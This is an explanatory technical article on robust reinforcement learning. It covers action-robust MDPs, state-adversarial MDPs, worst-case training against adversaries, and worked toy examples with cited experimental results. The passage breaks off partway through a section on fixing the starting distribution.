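# Action-robust and state-adversarial reinforcement learning: training policies to withstand wrong actions and wrong observations

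## The control loop and the points where it can be disturbed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn reward. The method has produced controllers for simulated and real robots, programs that play video games and Go, and parts of experimental driving systems. Engineers usually train an agent in a simulator and then use it somewhere else, where conditions are never quite the same. The floor may be more slippery, a motor may respond late, or a position sensor may drift. Any such difference between training and use is a deployment shift, and robust reinforcement learning aims to train agents that still do their job after one.

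Many methods in robust reinforcement learning use an adversary, a second decision-maker, real or imagined, that picks the worst perturbation for the agent within set limits. Action-robust methods let the adversary alter the agent's commands, while state-adversarial methods let it alter the agent's observations. Newer methods let it build the environment itself, including the walls of a maze. Each type of method prepares the agent for different faults. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of test environments, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the fragility of existing robust agents to the habit of preparing each one for a single type of disruption.

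### Policies and values

The usual model of the loop between agent and environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward the distance it covers in one step.

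A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards in one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy.

Training searches for the policy with the highest value. This search is easier in an ordinary MDP because there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, with no randomness and no memory. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) call this fact "quite surprising" in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. With some kinds of adversary, an optimal policy of this form is no longer guaranteed to exist.

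### One time step, and where an adversary can enter

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four moments. The environment is in a state, the agent receives an observation of it, the agent chooses an action, which the environment receives, and the environment then gives a reward and draws its next state. An adversary can corrupt what the agent and the environment exchange at any of these moments. It can also change the transition rule or design the whole environment before the run begins.

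| Point of entry | What the adversary changes | How the change reaches the return | A natural fault of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | The actual condition of the environment | Through the observation, the reward and the next state | A shove that leaves a robot leaning |
| Observation | Only what the agent receives | Through the agent's choice of action | Sensor noise or delay |
| Action | The command that the environment receives | Through the reward and the next state | A faulty motor |
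| Transition rule | The probabilities of the next states | Through every later state | A heavier load, more friction |
| Whole environment | Layout and physical parameters | Through everything that happens in the run | An unfamiliar building |

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that false observations do harm only if they change the agent's decision, whereas disturbing the dynamics at a single step alters the rest of the run. In this comparison, replacing an action counts as disturbing the dynamics. The environment receives a different action from the one the agent commanded, so from the agent's side it responds to commands by a different rule.

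Observations and actions are also easier to falsify in practice, because they are lists of numbers passed between programs, and any simulator allows those numbers to be changed. The other entries in the table require access to the simulator's internals. An adversary can also corrupt the reward, but this is a threat only during training, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The name can mislead, because the adversary changes what the agent observes and leaves the state itself alone. The agent acts on a false state ν(s), while the environment transitions from the true state s. The paper's example is a car that hits a wall because it plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. McMahan and colleagues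 use "state attack" for a change to the true state and "perceived-state attack" for the kind that Zhang and colleagues study.

Every adversary needs a limit, called the perturbation budget, because an agent could not plan against one that could do anything. For actions, the budget is a number α, either the probability that the adversary's action replaces the agent's or the adversary's weight in a weighted average of the two. For observations, it is usually a maximum distance ε from the true observation.

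Even a very small perturbation budget can be enough to do serious damage. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked trained policies for four Atari games, whose inputs were pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more. They computed the changes from the network's gradient, which measures how strongly its output responds to each input, so that some 28,000 tiny changes all pushed the output in the same harmful direction. The effects of random noise of that size would mostly cancel out. Converting the image back to ordinary 8-bit form erases changes this small, so this particular attack requires access to the numbers inside the software. The adversarial road paint they also imagine would need a much larger ε.

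### Maximin, regret and equilibrium

With an adversary in the loop, the value of a policy π also depends on the adversary's strategy ν. Maximin is the rule that judges each policy by its worst value and takes the policy for which that worst value is highest:

max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν).

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret across environments is as small as possible. Regret in an environment is the best achievable value there minus the value the agent gets. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

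Maximin and minimax regret can select different policies. Suppose there are only two policies, a cautious one that earns 4 in either of two environments and a bold one that earns 3 in the first and 20 in the second. Maximin selects the cautious policy because its worst result is 4, compared with 3 for the bold one. Minimax regret selects the bold policy because it earns at most 1 less than the better policy in either environment, while the cautious policy earns 16 less in the second.

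When the adversary's gain is exactly the agent's loss, the two play a zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, π\* and ν\*, from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

V(π, ν\*) ≤ V(π\*, ν\*) ≤ V(π\*, ν) for every π and every ν.

In an equilibrium pair (π\*, ν\*), no other policy does better against ν\* and no other adversary does more damage to π\*. If such a pair exists, the value is the same whichever player commits first. The players may need to randomize to reach it, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. If no equilibrium exists, the order of moves matters, and McMahan and colleagues argue that the agent should then plan as the player who commits first, in what game theorists call a Stackelberg game. This fits the usual situation, in which the policy is finished and in use before anybody attacks it.

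The robust MDP applies maximin to the transition rule. Instead of one set of transition probabilities the designer supplies an uncertainty set of them, and the worst member determines the value of each policy. The agent still sees the true state. Most of the theory assumes a rectangular uncertainty set, from which the adversary picks the worst case separately for each state or each state-action pair. The best worst-case value then obeys a recursion:

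V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where P(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s. This is the Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal values in an MDP, with a minimum added inside. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the recursion gives the right answer under rectangularity. The added minimum need not be expensive either: Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found uncertainty sets that reflect the statistical error in the data and add almost nothing to the computing time.

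### Why a worst case can stand in for an unknown shift

Most deployment shifts are not caused by an attacker. Training against an adversary is still useful because the designer does not know which shift will occur or how likely each one is, and optimizing for the worst case does not require this knowledge. If the deployment conditions fall within the adversary's budget, the policy's value under them is at least its worst value over that budget.

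Training against an adversary helps with a shift in conditions only if the shift resembles something the adversary could have done. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat simulator errors as extra forces, so that unexpectedly high friction becomes a push against the direction of motion at the points of contact. Tessler and colleagues treat a heavier robot the same way. Random noise is a poor substitute for such forces because, as Morimoto and Doya observe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the disturbances from a modelling error can be strongly correlated. A floor that is rougher than the simulated one is rougher at every step, so its effects add up.

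The worst-case value covers only the disturbances in the set the designer chose. A set of bounded pushes against a robot's joints does not include a fogged camera, and the designer cannot tell from the worst-case value that the real shift lies outside the set.

Caution can also reduce performance under the original conditions, as Morimoto and Doya's experiment shows on a small scale. Their robust controller and a standard one both learned to swing up a simulated 1-kilogram pendulum and hold it upright. When the weight rose to 3 kilograms and the friction to thirty times its original value, only the robust controller succeeded. On the original pendulum, however, the standard controller needed fewer swings.

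The performance lost to robustness grows with the perturbation budget. Schott and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the set of possible environments is so large that the policy chooses its actions uniformly at random. Pinto and colleagues note that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task, so the agent can't learn anything. Rectangularity can also add pessimism. A robot's unknown mass is the same wherever the robot stands, but a rectangular set allows the robot to be heavy when it climbs and light when it needs grip.

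In theory, a robust policy can never beat the best ordinary policy on nominal performance, the return with no perturbation present, because the best ordinary policy is defined as the one that maximises it. But Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, and on four simulated bodies, from a swimmer to a two-legged walker, the policies trained against an adversary earned more on average even after the adversary was removed. Tessler and colleagues saw similar gains and suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. The most likely explanation is that ordinary training stops well short of the optimum on such tasks and that training against an adversary brings the policy closer to it. A designer should not count on this gain, because it is a by-product of imperfect training.

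### Origins

The worst-case approach came from control engineering, where attention moved from optimality to robustness in the 1970s, according to Safonov and Fan (1997) in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*. H-infinity control followed in the 1980s. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as minimising a system's sensitivity to the worst possible disturbance. Morimoto and Doya applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Operations researchers had been studying uncertain transition probabilities since at least 1973, and the robust MDP took its standard form in two journal papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*). In 2017, Huang and colleagues and, independently, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) showed that barely visible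 changes to an image could ruin the play of a trained neural network policy. In the same year, Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them off balance. Tessler and colleagues defined action-robust MDPs in 2019, and the SA-MDP and the environment-generating adversary of Dennis and colleagues followed in 2020.

### The two-route problem

A small invented problem makes the different adversaries easy to compare by hand. An agent stands at a fork and can take the road or the ledge. The road pays 5 and the run ends. The ledge leads with equal chance to one of two places, ledge L or ledge M, where the agent must go left or right:

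| Action | Payoff on ledge L | Payoff on ledge M |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −100 |
| Right | −100 | 10 |

Rewards are undiscounted (γ = 1), which is harmless in a run of at most two decisions. An undisturbed agent takes the ledge, sees where it has arrived, goes left on L and right on M, and gets 10 every time. Taking the road instead has a regret of 5.

The payoff of 10 depends on the agent correctly observing which ledge it has reached and on the environment executing its command. If the agent trusts a false observation, or if the opposite of its command takes effect, the payoff drops to −100. The payoff from taking the road depends on neither condition. An adversary that could change only the even odds between L and M would not lower the agent's payoff, because the agent collects 10 on either ledge.

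## Training against wrongly executed actions

In the two-route problem, the agent on the ledge collects 10 only if the environment executes its chosen action. Training for failures requires a model of how actions go wrong, and Tessler and colleagues propose two. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the environment always executes a weighted average, (1 − α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's. Averaging only makes sense when actions are quantities, such as motor torques, whereas replacement also works for a choice between left and right.

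Suppose a car's steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and α is 0.1. If the agent commands 1 and the adversary commands −1, the car in the PR-MDP steers fully right on about nine steps out of ten and fully left on the rest. In the NR-MDP, the steering is 0.8 on every step. Tessler and colleagues therefore associate the PR-MDP with abrupt forces, such as a push, and the NR-MDP with constant ones, such as extra weight.

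In both models, the adversary sees the state and knows the agent's policy, but the two players choose their actions simultaneously. Both models apply maximin and become the ordinary MDP at α = 0. For larger α, the PR-MDP, unlike the NR-MDP, stays almost as easy to solve as an ordinary MDP.

### Solving the PR-MDP

Suppose the designer already knows the value V(s′) of every possible next state. An action a that the environment executes in state s is then worth

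Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the expected return from s is (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α Q(s, b). The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second, so each player can optimize its own term without regard to what the other is doing:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] + α min over b of [r(s, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, b) V(s′)].

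This is the Bellman equation with a second, adversarial term. Substituting any guess for V into the right-hand side multiplies its largest error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

Randomizing cannot help the agent. The expected value of a random choice is an average of the Q values of the actions it mixes, which is never higher than the largest of them. The equation is also the same at every time step, so the best action in a state never changes. The PR-MDP therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary (one fixed action in each state), like an ordinary MDP. The same reasoning applies to the adversary, so the two players have a Nash equilibrium without any randomness, as Tessler and colleagues prove. Simultaneous-move games do not generally have such an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none because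 the payoff depends on the combination of moves, whereas in the PR-MDP only one player's action takes effect at any step.

The agent still has to plan for the adversary, because V includes the interference it will meet later. On ledge L of the two-route problem, the agent goes left and the adversary goes right, so the ledge is worth

(1 − α) · 10 + α · (−100) = 10 − 110α,

and ledge M is worth the same by symmetry. The road pays 5, so it becomes the better choice once 10 − 110α falls below 5, which happens above α = 1/22, or about 4.5%. One wrong move in 22 is enough to make the cautious route optimal.

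An agent that commands the road can still end up on the ledge, because the adversary can also act at the fork. At α = 0.1, this happens one time in ten and the ledge is worth −1, so the agent's expected payoff is 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · (−1) = 4.4. An agent that commands the ledge, as an undisturbed agent would, gets −1.

### The hidden uncertainty set

If the adversary picks action b in state s with probability π̄(b | s), the agent's command a leads to s′ with probability

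(1 − α) p(s′ | s, a) + α Σ π̄(b | s) p(s′ | s, b),

where the sum runs over b, and the reward changes by the same mixture. Letting π̄ range over all adversary policies gives a set of environments. Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP is a robust MDP with this set as its uncertainty set, and that the set is rectangular. The designer never has to write it down. A single number, α, determines it, whereas a designer who starts from the robust MDP has to work out a plausible range for every transition probability.

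This convenience leaves the designer little control over what the set contains. Every environment in it is a mixture of outcomes that the agent's own actions could have produced. In the two-route problem, the set includes environments in which "left" fails on ledge L with probability up to α, but none in which the ledge leads to L 70% of the time and to M 30%, because no action at the fork changes those odds.

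Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, put the equivalence to practical use. Their agent has to imitate an expert from recordings of the states the expert passed through, but it trains in a simulator whose physics differs from the expert's world. Training on every environment in the uncertainty set would require many simulators. They instead keep one simulator and let an opponent take over the controls with a fixed probability. The argument depends on choosing that probability so that the real dynamics fall inside the set. (Their α is the agent's share of control, so an α of 0.9 in their paper corresponds to 0.1 here.)

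### When the best policy tosses a coin

The NR-MDP has no such split, because both players' choices go into the same executed action. For example, suppose a one-step problem has actions from −1 to 1, α = 1/2, and reward |x|, where x is the executed action, here the average of the two players' choices. If the agent always plays a, the adversary plays −a, and the reward is 0.

If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between −1 and 1, the reward is (1 + b)/2 half the time and (1 − b)/2 the other half, so it averages 0.5 whatever b the adversary plays. The agent cannot do better, because an adversary that plays 0 holds the reward to |a|/2. In the PR-MDP version of the same task, the agent gets the same expected reward without randomizing, with the agent playing 1 and the adversary playing 0.

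The effect also occurs when α is smaller. Tessler and colleagues use the reward x² in their proof. With this reward, the best fixed action guarantees (1 − 2α)² when α is at most 1/2, and the coin guarantees (1 − α)². At α = 0.1, these are 0.64 and 0.81. This matters for training because several of the most widely used continuous-control algorithms can only produce deterministic policies.

### What the adversary sees before it acts

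Flipping a coin works only because the adversary commits to its move before the coin lands. An adversary that sees the agent's realized action can answer 1 with −1 and −1 with 1, so every policy, random or not, earns 0. McMahan and colleagues study this order of moves, in which the adversary intercepts an action the agent has already issued. The adversary then has a deterministic best reply to each action, and the agent has no reason to randomize.

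In the PR-MDP, it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. The adversary's best replacement is the action with the lowest Q value, whatever the agent has commanded, so seeing the command doesn't help it. In the NR-MDP, the designer has to choose the order that fits the expected disturbance. An attacker who has broken into the link between a controller and its motors can read the commands, while a gust of wind doesn't depend on them.

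When the attacker moves second, the agent sees the true state and a run lasts a fixed number of steps H, McMahan and colleagues find the best defence by backward induction, which works from the last step to the first. The attacker's budget is a set B(s, a) of actions that it can substitute for a in state s. The value after the last step is 0. At each earlier step h, against an attacker who only wants to hurt the agent, the value is

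Vₕ(s) = max over a of min over a′ in B(s, a) of [rₕ(s, a′) + Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a′) Vₕ₊₁(s′)].

With S states and A actions, filling in the table takes at most about H · S² · A² operations, so it runs in polynomial time. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time against such an attacker when runs are endless and rewards are discounted. In both cases, the problem becomes NP-hard if the attacker can also falsify observations.

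The attacker in this model succeeds every time it acts, so only B limits it. If it can substitute any action anywhere in the two-route problem, it sends the agent to the ledge and then the wrong way, so the agent gets −100 whatever it commands. If the attacker can act only on the ledges, the agent takes the road and gets 5.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with pools of lava. The agent had 20 steps to cross between opposite corners. It earned 1 for each step on which it entered the goal or stayed there, and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could act only in two unguarded regions, around the other two corners. A policy trained without regard to attacks earned 3 when left alone and −160 under the best action attack. The defended policy went between the two regions and still earned 3. It gave up no reward because one of the shortest routes, at 18 moves,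 avoided both regions. In the two-route problem, the agent has to give up some reward to be safe.

### Policy iteration and learning from experience

For the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues adapt policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating policies and improving them. In each round, the algorithm first computes the agent's best response to a fixed adversary. This is an ordinary MDP problem because a fixed adversary is part of the environment. The algorithm then assigns the adversary, in each state, the action with the lowest Q value under the current pair of policies. This second step is a plain minimization only because the agent's and adversary's actions contribute separately to the value in the PR-MDP. In the NR-MDP, the second step requires solving a small game in every state, with randomized strategies allowed.

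A soft variant moves the adversary only part of the way. The new adversary plays the old policy with weight 1 − η and the newly computed one with weight η, where η is a step size between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium value by at most

1 − η + γη = 1 − η(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and full steps (η = 1), this factor is 0.99, and halving the error takes up to 69 rounds. With η = 0.1, it takes up to about 690 rounds. The values approach the equilibrium from above, so stopping early gives a value that overstates what the agent can guarantee.

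Tessler and colleagues expect the soft variant to tolerate estimation errors better, but they leave the error analysis open because a small change in the adversary can completely change the agent's best reply. In the two-route problem with α = 0.1, an adversary that starts out harmless will, after some soft updates, go the wrong way on the ledge with probability q, which makes the ledge worth 10 − 11q. With η = 0.1, the sixth update raises q above 5/11, and the agent's best reply switches from the ledge to the road.

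Policy iteration needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, showed how an agent can learn the solution from experience when the task is small enough to list every state in a table. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every Q value. On most steps it executes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. With probability α it instead plays the adversary's part and executes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the current policy's true worst-case value lies between the two estimates, and the gap between them limits how far the policy can be from the optimum. The designer can therefore stop training once the gap is small enough.

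Liu and colleagues measure learning efficiency by cumulative regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable worst-case value, added up over all training runs. This differs from regret across environments. With rewards between 0 and 1 and K runs of H steps each, cumulative regret grows in proportion to √(SAH³K), and getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of SAH³/ε² runs. Both figures omit logarithmic factors and apply when K is large and ε is small.

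The ordinary MDP is the special case α = 0, and the known lower bounds for learning an ordinary MDP have the same form, so protecting against replaced actions takes almost no extra experience. The best bounds for general two-player learning algorithms are larger by a factor of A or H². The factor of A probably arises because a general algorithm has to learn the effect of every pair of actions, whereas in the PR-MDP an action has the same effect whoever chose it. A simpler version of the algorithm, which stores no model of the environment, needs on the order of SAH⁵/ε² runs.

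These bounds describe how the amount of training needed grows, but they can't be used to estimate the actual number of runs. For a grid of 48 cells, 4 moves and 100 steps per run, S · A · H³ is already 192 million. Liu and colleagues used a grid of this size, Cliff Walking, in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100. They trained with α = 0.2 and then replaced some of the agent's moves with either random moves or steps toward the cliff. Overall, the robust policy received much more reward than one from a comparable algorithm without an adversary.

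### Training two networks against each other

Robots have too many states for a table, so Tessler and colleagues adapted the soft method to neural networks, starting from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG trains two networks: an actor, which outputs an action for each state, and a critic, which estimates Q. Training adjusts the actor's outputs to raise the critic's estimate. The action-robust version adds a third network, the adversary, whose outputs are adjusted to lower that estimate. The critic learns the value of the actor and adversary acting together.

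In the PR-MDP, each player follows the slope of Q at its own action, while in the NR-MDP both follow the slope at the blended action. Each player's update is proportional to its share of control, which is 1 − α for the actor and α for the adversary.

The theory covers little of this method. The convergence proof concerns the PR-MDP with exact values and a full best response in every round, whereas the actor takes only a few gradient steps between adversary updates (ten for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP, in the settings Tessler and colleagues chose). Both networks are deterministic, which is harmless in the PR-MDP but can rule out the best policy in the NR-MDP. Tessler and colleagues call the method a heuristic. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a simulation study of public policy, applies the same heuristic outside robotics. Its NR-MDP adversary represents people who act against a directive, such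 as lockdown violators. It also notes that no theoretical bounds hold with neural networks.

Tessler and colleagues tested the PR-MDP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot control. In theory, it should not matter whether the actor or the adversary gets more updates, but performance dropped when the adversary got more. They suggest that the actor may have had too little training, or that a fast-learning adversary may have driven it to a poor solution. The PR-MDP policy also did worse than ordinary DDPG on an inverted pendulum. They had tuned the settings on a one-legged hopping robot, and the adversary may have been too strong for the pendulum, where one bad push topples the pole.

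They also tested a variant in which the agent gathered its data undisturbed and used the adversary only in the training calculations. The NR-MDP policies kept most of their improvement, while the PR-MDP policies lost theirs. Part of the PR-MDP's benefit seems to come from exploration, since an adversary that occasionally takes control leads the agent to states it would not otherwise visit. Even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs to explore, PR-MDP training beat the baseline.

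### Replacing the adversary network with a calculation

A second network takes a lot of computation to train and can fail to find the worst perturbation. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does not use one. In its model, the environment executes a + δ, where the adversary picks the offset δ and each component of δ has magnitude at most ε. This is close to the NR-MDP. With actions between −1 and 1, an NR-MDP adversary can put the executed action anywhere within α of (1 − α)a, whereas the offset adversary can put it anywhere within ε of a, so it does not also shrink every action toward zero.

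The method uses a critic, Q_adv, that learns the value of an action on the assumption that the worst offset will follow at every later step. Its training target is

r(s, a) + γ · min over δ of the average of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ),

where a′ is the policy's next action. The adversary exists only as the minimum in this formula. To approximate the minimum, Nie and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which moves δ downhill on Q_adv in small steps and brings it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The minimum stands outside the average over a′, so this adversary, like that of Tessler and colleagues, commits itself before it sees the realized action. The agent can gather its data in an undisturbed environment.

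A policy trained on Q_adv alone could become too cautious, so the method also uses an ordinary critic. It updates the policy with a weighted sum of the gradients from the two critics, with a weight ω between 0.4 and 0.6. In the version for deterministic policies, if the two gradients conflict (their dot product is negative), the method first removes from each the component that opposes the other, a technique called gradient surgery.

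Nie and colleagues prove that, with exact values and exact minimization, no round lowers the worst-case value and the process converges to the optimal robust policy. In practice, gradient descent may miss the worst offset, which makes Q_adv too high and the policy look safer than it is.

They added the method to two standard algorithms, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and PPO (which trains stochastic policies and limits how far each update can change them). The table shows the TD3 version's average returns on four simulated bodies, without an attack and under the strongest attack they tried. The column for Tessler and colleagues shows the better of the PR-MDP and NR-MDP results in each case.

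| Body | Attack | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 |
| Ant | Strongest | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Two-legged walker | None | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Two-legged walker | Strongest | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | None | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper | Strongest | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| Half-cheetah | None | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
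| Half-cheetah | Strongest | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

The new method has the best result in every row, but its margins under attack are modest except on the ant. On the other three bodies, its policies still lose about three quarters of their return, so training protects them only partly. The strongest attack chooses its offsets with a Q_adv trained for the policy under attack. The defence uses the same kind of calculation, so an attack of a different design might do more damage.

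Tessler and colleagues' method scores surprisingly low on the ant and the half-cheetah. In their own experiments, action-robust training matched or beat its baseline on most bodies, so a return of 705 against 5,548 is more likely due to a failed training run or poor settings than to a flaw in the PR-MDP or NR-MDP. Nie and colleagues tuned ε and ω for each task, which may explain part of the difference.

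Two of their comparisons help explain why the method works. Without gradient surgery, the hopper's undisturbed return fell from 3,618 to 3,073, slightly below plain TD3. In the PPO version, replacing Q_adv with an ordinary critic reduced the hopper's return under the strongest attack from 2,575 to 1,852. An ordinary critic evaluates the harm of the current offset as if no more will follow, but an adversary that acts at every step can benefit from pushes whose damage shows later.

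### Adversaries with forces of their own

The adversaries described so far act through the agent's own controls. Pinto and colleagues compare this to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. In their own method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the environment executes the agent's command in full, and the adversary applies separate forces to the simulated body at points the designer chooses. The hopper's adversary pushes on its foot and the walker's on both feet, while the half-cheetah's can also push on the torso. The agent cannot apply such forces itself because it can only turn its joints.

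The next state therefore depends on two different kinds of action, the robot's action a and the adversary's force w, through p(s′ | s, a, w). A sideways blow to the foot may produce a motion that no combination of the robot's own torques could, and such a motion lies outside the uncertainty set of any PR-MDP. The designer can also use knowledge of the robot to direct the adversary's forces at its weak points. Pinto and colleagues suggest giving the adversary "super-powers", such as the ability to change friction or mass suddenly.

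The adversary is limited by the size of its forces rather than by a share of control. Because the two players act simultaneously and their actions combine, the PR-MDP's simple solution is not available, and the best policy may have to be random. Pinto and colleagues train the agent for a number of rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against the fixed agent, and repeat. They do not solve for the equilibrium, and the alternation is not guaranteed to converge. Both players use random policies and trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that keeps each update small. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to one particular pattern of pushes.

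Very large forces make the training unstable, which remains the method's main weakness. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) note that the adversary can learn faster than the agent and overwhelm it. Action-robust models avoid this problem by limiting the adversary to a share of the controls, but Lee and Lee consider these models better suited to unreliable actions than to a lasting change in the dynamics.

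Their own remedy scores the adversary by the cost it inflicts divided by the total squared size of its pushes. A bigger push then raises the score only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force does. The direction of the agent's own updates stays the same. On a double inverted pendulum, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of all the methods they compared at every force level, including one beyond the range used in training. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. The ratio resembles the one that H-infinity control minimizes, but it is measured only against the adversary that training happened to produce, not the worst possible one, so it gives no formal guarantee.

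## Why false observations are harder to plan against

An agent whose commands go wrong still knows where it is. On ledge L of the two-route problem, it knows that left is the best move, though the environment may not carry it out. With false observations, several different states can look the same to the agent, so it must use the same rule for choosing an action in all of them and can no longer plan for each state separately.

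In their SA-MDP, Zhang and colleagues require the false state ν(s) that the agent sees to come from a perturbation set B(s), which usually contains the states within ε of the true state s. They assume that the adversary chooses ν(s) based only on the current state and uses the same rule at every step.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Once the policy is finished, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP problem. The adversary's "action" in state s is the observation ŝ that it shows, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Showing ŝ leads to s′ with probability

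Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the agent's actions a. In a finite problem, a worst adversary therefore always exists, it needs no randomness, and the same adversary does the most damage from every starting state. The policy's value under it satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. As with the PR-MDP, repeated substitution converges to the solution. In a task small enough for a table, a designer can compute exactly what the worst observation errors would cost a given policy.

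McMahan and colleagues extend this result to attackers that can also change the true state, the action and the reward. They treat each of the four points in a time step where the attacker can act as a separate step, with a discount factor of γ^(1/4). The resulting MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem, provided the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker doesn't change them. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the policy in advance, because it can run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the agent as part of the environment.

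The agent's own problem has no such shortcut. In the robust MDP and the PR-MDP, the agent's choice in state s appears only in the equation for V(s), so the equation can include a maximum over actions. In the SA-MDP, π(· | ŝ) appears in the equation of every state that the adversary can disguise as ŝ. Changing π(· | ŝ) to raise the value of one of those states can lower the value of another.

### Three states and no best policy

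Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the conflict with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. "Move" takes the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1, and "stay" leaves it where it is. Moving in S1 gives a reward of 1, as does staying in S2 or S3, and the other choices give 0. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

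| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3, with no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under the worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move or stay with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The undisturbed optimum loses everything because the adversary can show S1 as S2, which makes the agent stay when it should move, and S2 and S3 as S1, which makes it move when it should stay. The same attack works against every deterministic policy that moves on some observations and stays on others. The other three policies in the table ignore their observations, so the adversary cannot affect them.

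No memoryless policy, including these, is best from every state. To earn 100 from S2, a policy must stay there at every step. Since the adversary can make S2 look like any state, the policy must stay whatever it observes, so it earns 0 from S1, where the coin-tossing policy earns 50. A weaker guarantee that holds in an ordinary MDP also fails here, namely that for any random policy, some deterministic policy is at least as good from every state.

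The coin-tossing policy is an extreme case of a more general protection. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy can lose only a little if no false observation available to the adversary changes its action probabilities much. A policy with the same action probabilities in every state loses nothing to the adversary, but it also gives up whatever it could have gained by using accurate observations.

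### Fixing the starting distribution

A designer usually knows something about where runs begin, and can drop the demand for a policy that is best from every state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, take this approach for teams of agents, each with its own adversary. A single agent is the simplest case. They weight the worst-case value from each state by the probability that a run starts there:

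max over π of min over ν of Σ Pr(s₀) V(s₀),

where V(s₀) is the value from s₀ when the agent follows π and the adversary follows ν.

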